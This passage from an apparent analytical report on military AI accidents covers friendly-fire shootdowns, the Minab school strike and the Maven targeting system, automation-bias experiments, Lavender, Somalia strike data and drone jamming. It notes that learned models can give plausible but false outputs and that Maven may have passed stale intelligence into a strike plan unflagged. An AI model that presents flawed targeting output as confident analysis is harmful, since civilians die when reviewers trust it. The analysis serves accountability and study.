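Three days before that crash, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two aviators ejected, and the second passed a plane-length or two behind the other jet.

The ship's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks, but the crew on watch believed both were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected ships well beyond the Gettysburg, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended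 Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its investigators still held the ship's captain responsible, because the ship as a whole had enough information to show that the decision to fire was wrong.

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four more US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the Iran war. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the morning of 2 March, local time, and all six crew survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). TWZ relays a later Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot them down, rather than a ground battery as first seemed likely, but neither country had confirmed this when Air Data News published *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*. On 4 December, another US aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz,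 and the pilot survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) quotes the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" after Iranian drone and missile attacks.

Nobody has publicly attributed any of these four losses to an automatic classifier. If fighter pilots caused them all, they mostly show that people misidentify aircraft even when software plays little part. In 1994 two American pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people. A fair test of automated air defence would compare its error rate with that of crews who work without it, but the public record doesn't contain enough data to do that.

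### Are such accidents normal?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

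Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied with what became high-reliability theory. They had studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US aircraft carriers, which all resembled Perrow's dangerous systems but had few serious accidents. They credited constant training, people checking each other's work, and a willingness to report mistakes. They also credited letting whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank; even a junior sailor, for example, can stop a landing on a carrier.

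The Tornado shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. The failed transponder, missing codes, late shipment of radios and broad rule for classifying missiles need not have been fatal individually, but together they left the Patriot crew one minute to discover that their screen was wrong. The F/A-18 shootdown fits even better, because the second battery should have been a safeguard but made the error more convincing.

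But the high-reliability camp can point out that nearly all of this was foreseeable. Exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of the IFF system, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Iran could have saved Flight 752 by closing its airspace, whatever was wrong with the launcher.

The Gettysburg case doesn't fit either theory well. The ship belonged to a carrier strike group, which is close to the Berkeley researchers' model of a reliable organisation, although they had studied flight decks rather than air defence under fire. It had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. The US Navy blamed a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which are roughly the habits that their theory prescribes. Defenders of the theory can therefore say that discipline lapsed and an accident followed. That defence makes the theory hard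 to refute, because investigators can nearly always find a lapse after an accident. The rival theory has the same problem, since they can nearly always find complexity too. The more useful point is probably that war makes reliability harder to maintain, because it splits up units that should train together and keeps broken equipment in use. The fleet's commander admitted misjudging how far those risks had built up.

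### What changes when the classifier learns from data

The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and say what was wrong with them. A neural network has no such criteria to examine. It passes the radar data through thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and engineers usually cannot tell which ones caused it to classify a Tornado as a missile. They can add similar flights to the training data and retrain the model, but this can also change how it classifies other flights, including some that nobody thinks to test again.

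A learned model's failures are harder to predict for the same reason. Someone who knew Patriot's rules could have worked out on paper that a fast jet with a dead transponder might satisfy them while descending towards a battery. With a learned model, engineers mostly have to find such cases by testing, and an enemy or a new theatre of war will produce some they did not test. The errors may also be harder to notice, because current AI tends to produce plausible but false outputs instead of failing obviously, as Kahn and colleagues point out.

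A learned model could also prevent some of these accidents. One trained on thousands of landings might have recognised the Tornado's descent, and one with access to flight plans might have matched the Airbus to a late departure. Developers can test such a model on far more flights than a crew sees in a career. But crews might lose some or all of this benefit, because people tend to check a consistently accurate system less.

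After an error, investigators could run the model again on the recorded radar data to see whether it makes the same mistake. That would establish what the software showed the crew, even if nobody could fully explain the output. But this only works if the unit has kept the data and the exact version of the model, and the armed forces let investigators see both.

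## What part did AI play in the strike on the school at Minab?

American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. No one has published an account in which software ordered the attack, but people dispute whether the Maven Smart System, which helped to choose the war's targets, was one of the causes. The school had stood in the same place for about a decade, so planners could have checked it at any time, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide what was on its screen.

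Satellite pictures, videos, a list of the dead and a few on-the-record statements establish what happened on the ground, but almost all the information about what went on inside the American military comes from unnamed officials.

### A naval building becomes a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school taught children of Revolutionary Guard families alongside other local children, in a building that once belonged to a Guard naval base. Satellite pictures show that a fence went up separating the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016 (The New York Times, 2026). Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to early 2016 at the latest. A play area is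 visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school even turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets in which each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the Times that the DIA's entry still labelled the school a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received it. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

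At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. An American official separately told the Associated Press (AP) that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

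The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age is a poor excuse, because a 2018 satellite picture already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Reviewers may have relied on the label "naval facility" and not looked for a school, or they may never have opened the picture.

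Two other safeguards could have caught the mistake: the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which cover schools, hospitals and mosques, and review by civilian-harm officials. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the AP that the lists were known to be out of date and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped efforts to update them. According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

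Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the other safeguard, alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes anyway, including this one. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither account makes clear whether that platform was Maven or another program.

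### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close, and staff in Minab called parents and asked them to come early. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, but one father told the Post he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when it was hit.

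The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and the United States was the only country in the war that had Tomahawks. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number at three, and the AP could not verify the number.

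The death tolls differ, partly because Iran published no list of names. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Iranian officials also gave a figure of at least 175. Cohen cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all, so 168 sometimes means everyone who died and sometimes only the children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The count based on names is the most reliable, and all these totals are well above the threshold of 100 for a serious military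 AI accident.

That threshold also requires the killing to be unintended. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Just Security argues that the equivalent crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent, and that an error arising from stale database entries falls well short of it. Evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification could change that conclusion, but CNN's sources described warnings that the intelligence was old, not that the building was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the lesser charge that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. So far, nobody has produced evidence that the commanders knew they were attacking a school, so the killing seems to have been unintended.

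### What Maven did in the war

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven existed. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and the software compares ways to strike them by time, distance and fuel. Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which could summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary English. Officials told the Times that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest.

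Much of this is most useful against targets that move or that nobody has found yet. Albergotti reports that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list the military had built over decades. Maven handled such targets too. The Post's sources, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that Maven suggested targets during the planning of the campaign, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The sources described the campaign as a whole and did not say what Maven had done with the school.

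A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more attention than that, because many people worked in parallel and, according to the Israeli military, the United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours preparing their lists. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have had a fresh check. By 11 March the American total had reached 5,500. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

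Speed also protected American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A late warning about a missile battery is useless, but the benefit of speed is much less obvious when the target is a naval base that had been in the same place for years. Spending a few more hours on recent pictures of Minab would have done little harm, unless commanders needed to hit everything at once before Iran could respond.

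### From "human error" to over-reliance on AI

Critics blamed AI for the strike almost immediately. The Times reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible. But officials said the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and more likely a common human error. A former senior defence official supported this view, telling the Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and that this site was probably already among them.

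A week later Albergotti went further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this mistake and that the problem was too little use of it. Image-comparison software could have detected the new walls, and an internet search could have found the school. But human reviewers normally requested a software comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

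The Guardian then published an essay, excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, blaming the targeting bureaucracy. The essay stressed that the campaign's targeting ran on Maven, but the underlying record of the building was years out of date. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* described a similar analysis, according to which Claude played no decisive part. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also thinks the organisation failed. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

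In May, Klare reported a preliminary Central Command assessment that somebody had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he still considered AI's role unclear. In July, CNN's report about the ignored warnings shifted attention to the senior commanders.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day of the war, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Erfan adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. The Pentagon has published no conclusion, and Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI alongside old intelligence,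 old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, therefore overstates the evidence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and cannot correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg had not claimed otherwise.

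Some catalogues of AI accidents already list Minab. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. The summary should not count as independent evidence, because it is AI-generated and appeared two days after officials had told reporters that technology was probably not to blame.

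### Source, carrier or multiplier

The accounts of Minab disagree less when one asks separately whether AI made the error, whether it passed the error on while removing a check, and whether it multiplied the number of attacks.

Hardly anyone who knows the case now claims that AI made the original error. The DIA's entry was wrong before Maven processed it. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade began in much the same way, when the CIA gave the military wrong data and planners assumed that the agency had checked it. The officials who spoke in March were probably right to blame people and old data for the original error, and Palantir's statement about the underlying data is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI made it.

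It is a weaker answer to the charge that Maven passed the error on. Just Security wrote that AI may not have created the error but may have "laundered" it into the strike plan by making it look like the result of analysis, which closely fits Bloomberg's account. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which only copies current military tasks can make that type of error happen faster.

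Maven was a cause in this sense, though, only if a slower review without it would have been more likely to catch the mistake. Let *h* be the chance that a hurried review with Maven misses the school, and *u* the chance that an unhurried review without it does. If the unhurried review catches everything the hurried one would, then, given that the hurried review missed the school, the chance that an unhurried one would have saved it is (*h* − *u*) / *h*. If *h* is 80%, that chance is 50% when *u* is 40%, but only about 6% when *u* is 75%.

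Nobody knows the real values, and the evidence about *u* is mixed. An analyst recognised the school in 2019, so a careful person could recognise it. But other people reviewed the building and did not change the entry, apparently including some who had plenty of time.

CNN's account seems to conflict with the idea that staff trusted the software too much. If a program warned commanders that their data were old and they approved the strikes anyway, they trusted software too little, at least on that point. Both reports could still be true. The warnings may have appeared in an older database, or covered thousands of entries at once, while Maven showed different people a list without warnings later in the process. Senior commanders may also have waived the checks, and junior staff may have assumed Maven would make up for it. Or one group of sources may be shifting the blame, since people who worked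 on the targeting have an interest in faulting either the generals or the software.

It is in some ways easier to argue that AI contributed by increasing the number of strikes. Without Maven, the first day might have seen about 100 strikes instead of more than 1,000, based on CSIS's figures. Fewer strikes would have left analysts more time for each target and might have pushed Minab to a later day. That delay could have saved the children even if nobody corrected the database. Iran had ordered its schools to close about half an hour before the reported time of the strike, so the building would probably have been empty by the next morning.

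But Iran's navy was one of the war's top priorities, and the base might well have been among the first 100 targets anyway. And commanders, not Maven, chose the pace.

Maven could have been among the causes even if Palantir is right that its software was not at fault. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Maven recommended the site and that staff relied on the recommendation instead of checking, Minab was a serious military AI accident. That currently seems more likely than not, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from one news organisation's unnamed sources, with some support from the assessment Klare described.

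### The facts that would decide it

The history of the building's database entry would show whether it was on a target list before Maven processed it. If it was not, and Maven produced an aiming point from the old label and other data, AI would be closer to the source of the error than almost anyone now suggests. Whether Maven did this is still unresolved. The Times reports that officers created the coordinates, while the Post's sources say Maven issued coordinates for the campaign in general.

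Maven's logs from late February should show how it presented the school to its users. A highly ranked recommendation with no date for the underlying intelligence would support Bloomberg's account, while just a copy of the DIA entry, marked as years old, would suggest that the software was little to blame. The logs might also show whether the warnings CNN described appeared on the same screen, and who dismissed them. Rerunning the case would require the version of Maven in use that day, because Central Command and Palantir have since changed the system.

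Investigators would also need to know what people did after the recommendation. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command did this. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If staff skipped it because they trusted Maven, that would be strong evidence that the software displaced a check. If commanders waived it for the whole opening wave, most of the blame would shift to them. If analysts vetted the target properly and still missed the school, *u* was probably high and Maven made little difference.

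The Pentagon may already have many of these answers. Lawmakers say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation report in April. Central Command then held on to it because, a US official said, failures going back years needed further investigation. As of early July, according to Cohen, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike, though the US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October.

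On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. The closest a senior officer has come to doing so in public is Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

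## Do people catch the errors of targeting software?

Whether Maven was a cause of the Minab strike depends partly on how often reviewers miss errors that software passes on to them. No armed force has published that rate. Three experiments have measured something similar with volunteers, and the two with military participants suggest that people distrust targeting software more often than they follow it blindly. Some accounts of the war in Gaza suggest the opposite.

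### Three experiments

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the tail to judge whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with seven or ten seconds per aircraft and some features obscured. In most rounds, after participants had answered, a teammate offered advice and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

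After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. During practice, with feedback and no time limit, participants identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, which is close to chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore some evidence about who listens to AI, but it shows little about who catches its errors.

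Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were about university age and had attended university. This time they separated good AI advice from bad, and used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time (95% confidence interval 4% to 12%) and civilians about 18% of the time (15% to 21%). These estimates adjust for skill in the practice rounds, where the cadets did much better.

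The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% looks too high in that comparison.

The researchers counted people as rejecting advice whenever they kept their first answer. The paper says it analyses only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, but its 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the sample may include rounds in which the AI agreed. If it does, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who were already right and whose AI teammate agreed with them. Such cases would account for about 200 of the cadets' 229 rejections if they got 77% of their first answers right, as they did during practice.

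Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgement, and outside the experiment it usually would be. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also suggests that a reassuring label can make people less cautious.

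*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closest to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detail about the evidence. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

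Reviewers who approve fewer of the software's strikes aren't necessarily better at spotting its errors, though. Suppose they approve 90% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80% of those that software proposes, and choose which ones to reject at random. They are averse to the algorithm, yet they still approve 80% of its mistakes. For accidents, it matters whether people reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Likewise, the extra detail is an improvement only if it helps people tell good strikes from bad ones.

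### From a survey to a war

The AI in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, which gave an attentive person plenty of reason to keep checking. A targeting program with that error rate would be useless. If a program is wrong about 2% of its targets, a reviewer sees 49 correct targets for every mistake, and after a few hundred it must be tempting to stop looking closely.

Participants could also check the advice against a picture, whereas an officer reviewing a target may see only the software's summary. Studying that summary for longer won't help if the underlying record is out of date, as it was at Minab. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. These errors may matter more in practice than the ones the study measured.

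The organisation around a reviewer can also affect whether errors are caught. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. In a war, an officer who rejects many targets slows everyone down, and the commander may want a certain number by morning. Kahn and colleagues note that if staff are required by standing procedures to trust an algorithm too much, the result could be just as bad even if no individual is biased. Anger may matter too. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

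On balance, a fast air campaign probably leads to less checking than these experiments suggest, although some differences between the two favor more checking. Real deaths might make people more careful than imaginary ones do, and experienced operators learn where their software tends to fail.

### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the military had authorised wide use of the list after a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

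Israel's military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

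According to an article in the NZ Herald, Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Other software searches years of satellite pictures for tiny changes that might reveal a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader said this software cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An intelligence analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

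The existence of a vetting step does not show how long it took. Abraham's account relies on anonymous officers' descriptions of what they and their colleagues did, while Israel's reply mostly describes what its rules require. Both could be accurate if practice fell short of the rules in the first weeks of the war or differed between units.

The 10% error rate is also hard to interpret because commanders choose the score at which a name goes on the list. If the scores are accurate, a little under 10% of people who score just over 90% don't belong on the list, compared with almost 30% of people who score just over 70%. Lowering the cut-off therefore adds names and increases the share that are wrong, even if the software stays the same.

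A quick look at each name would catch only some of these mistakes. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three stages: deciding which kinds of people the law allows an army to attack, classifying a particular person as one of them, and identifying and locating that person. Checking that the target is a man might reveal that the software has located somebody's wife, but not that it has misclassified a male civil servant as a fighter.

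If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and nobody has published how many of the wrongly listed people it killed. But if it killed only 3% of them, 111 people died, enough for a serious military AI accident. It would be an unusual accident because commanders would have known roughly how often the list was wrong, but each death would still be unintended in the narrow sense that the commander meant to kill a militant.

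### Maven's early accuracy and the deaths in Somalia

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that the first generation of models did worse, with accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the software that Central Command used in Iran.

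They also leave out how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, the error that matters most to civilians. A program that recognises 60% of tanks misses the other 40%, which may get soldiers killed, but that figure doesn't show how many buses it labels as tanks.

Somalia allows a rough comparison of strikes before and after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's reporting that Maven reached Baledogle air base, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

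Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If they had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be chance.

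Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without the software.

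The death toll is in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command still maintained that more than a decade of attacks in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties. They were a woman and a child, killed in a US strike near El Buur in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that a Pentagon inquiry found the people involved in that strike had followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after Maven arrived, but it is not known whether Maven played any part in it.

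*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the figures can't show that Maven increased harm either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

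Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is unusually clear. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. A survivor, Barakat, lost an arm, and said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat, which they could do only because Maven had found it.

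### How better software can cause more wrongful strikes

The number of wrongful strikes is the number of targets, times the share that the software misidentifies, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. With 1,000 targets, 2% misidentified and 80% of errors caught, there are 20 errors and reviewers miss four. Changing the terms gives these results:

| Change | Targets | Misidentified | Errors caught | Wrongful strikes |
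|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| More targets | 5,000 | 2% | 80% | 20 |
| Better software | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 2 |
| More careful review | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Better software, hastier review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Better software, more targets | 5,000 | 1% | 80% | 10 |
| Better software, more targets, hastier review | 5,000 | 1% | 50% | 25 |

Software that is twice as accurate halves the number of wrongful strikes if nothing else changes. But if reviewers relax in response and catch only half the errors, there are more wrongful strikes than with the original software. With five times as many targets, reviewers would have to catch 92% of the better software's errors to keep wrongful strikes at four. If each wrongful strike kills four people, the 25 in the last row kill 100.

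The terms also affect one another, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a headquarters has 100 hours of review time a day, and reviewers catch half of the remaining errors with every 20 minutes they spend on a target. With 100 targets a day, they can spend an hour on each and catch 87.5% of the errors. With 1,000 targets a day, they can spend six minutes on each and catch about 19%. If 2% of targets are misidentified, wrongful strikes rise from one every four days to about 16 a day. Ten times as many targets therefore lead to about 65 times as many wrongful strikes. Software that is twice as accurate would only reduce the number to about eight a day.

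The real relationship between review time and errors is unknown, and some errors, such as those in a shared database, may survive any amount of review. If commanders have a fixed list of 100 targets, they can spend the hours that faster software saves on checking them, and better software should then mean fewer wrongful strikes. So a lot depends on whether they use the software to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. In the Iran war, the United States mostly seems to have used it to strike more targets.

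### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, thinks the greater danger of decision-support systems is that fast target generation erodes restraint. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University argue that this happens even if the software makes no mistakes and every strike is legal.

The laws of war permit some attacks but never require an army to attack a lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they couldn't find and process any more. Software removes much of the limit on finding and processing targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, which would be more than 18,000 a year.

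The proportionality rule also applies to each attack separately. It prohibits harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose each strike kills one civilian and passes that test. An army that attacks every target would kill 100 civilians a year in the first case and more than 18,000 in the second, and every strike would comply with the rule. None of those foreseen deaths would count towards a serious military AI accident.

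Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. Without the software, armies in a bitter urban war might destroy much less, or they might keep striking as widely as human analysts allowed. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without this technology, which suggests that a shortage of precise targets does not always lead to restraint. The argument is probably strongest for armies that would refuse to bomb an area indiscriminately but feel free to strike any individual target their lawyers approve.

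Shereshevsky and Shany discuss one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow it only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and a defender that knew the civilian limit would have a reason to put more of its soldiers and weapons among civilians.

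## How does radio jamming push drones toward attacking on their own?

A person can catch a weapon's error only if they can see what it is about to hit and can still stop it. In Ukraine, both armies take that ability away from drone pilots by jamming, or drowning out, radio and navigation signals. Engineers have responded by moving more of the pilot's work into software on the drone.

### What jamming does to a piloted drone

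The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its camera sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Losing either the video or the control signal near the target usually wastes the drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal, and the video can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

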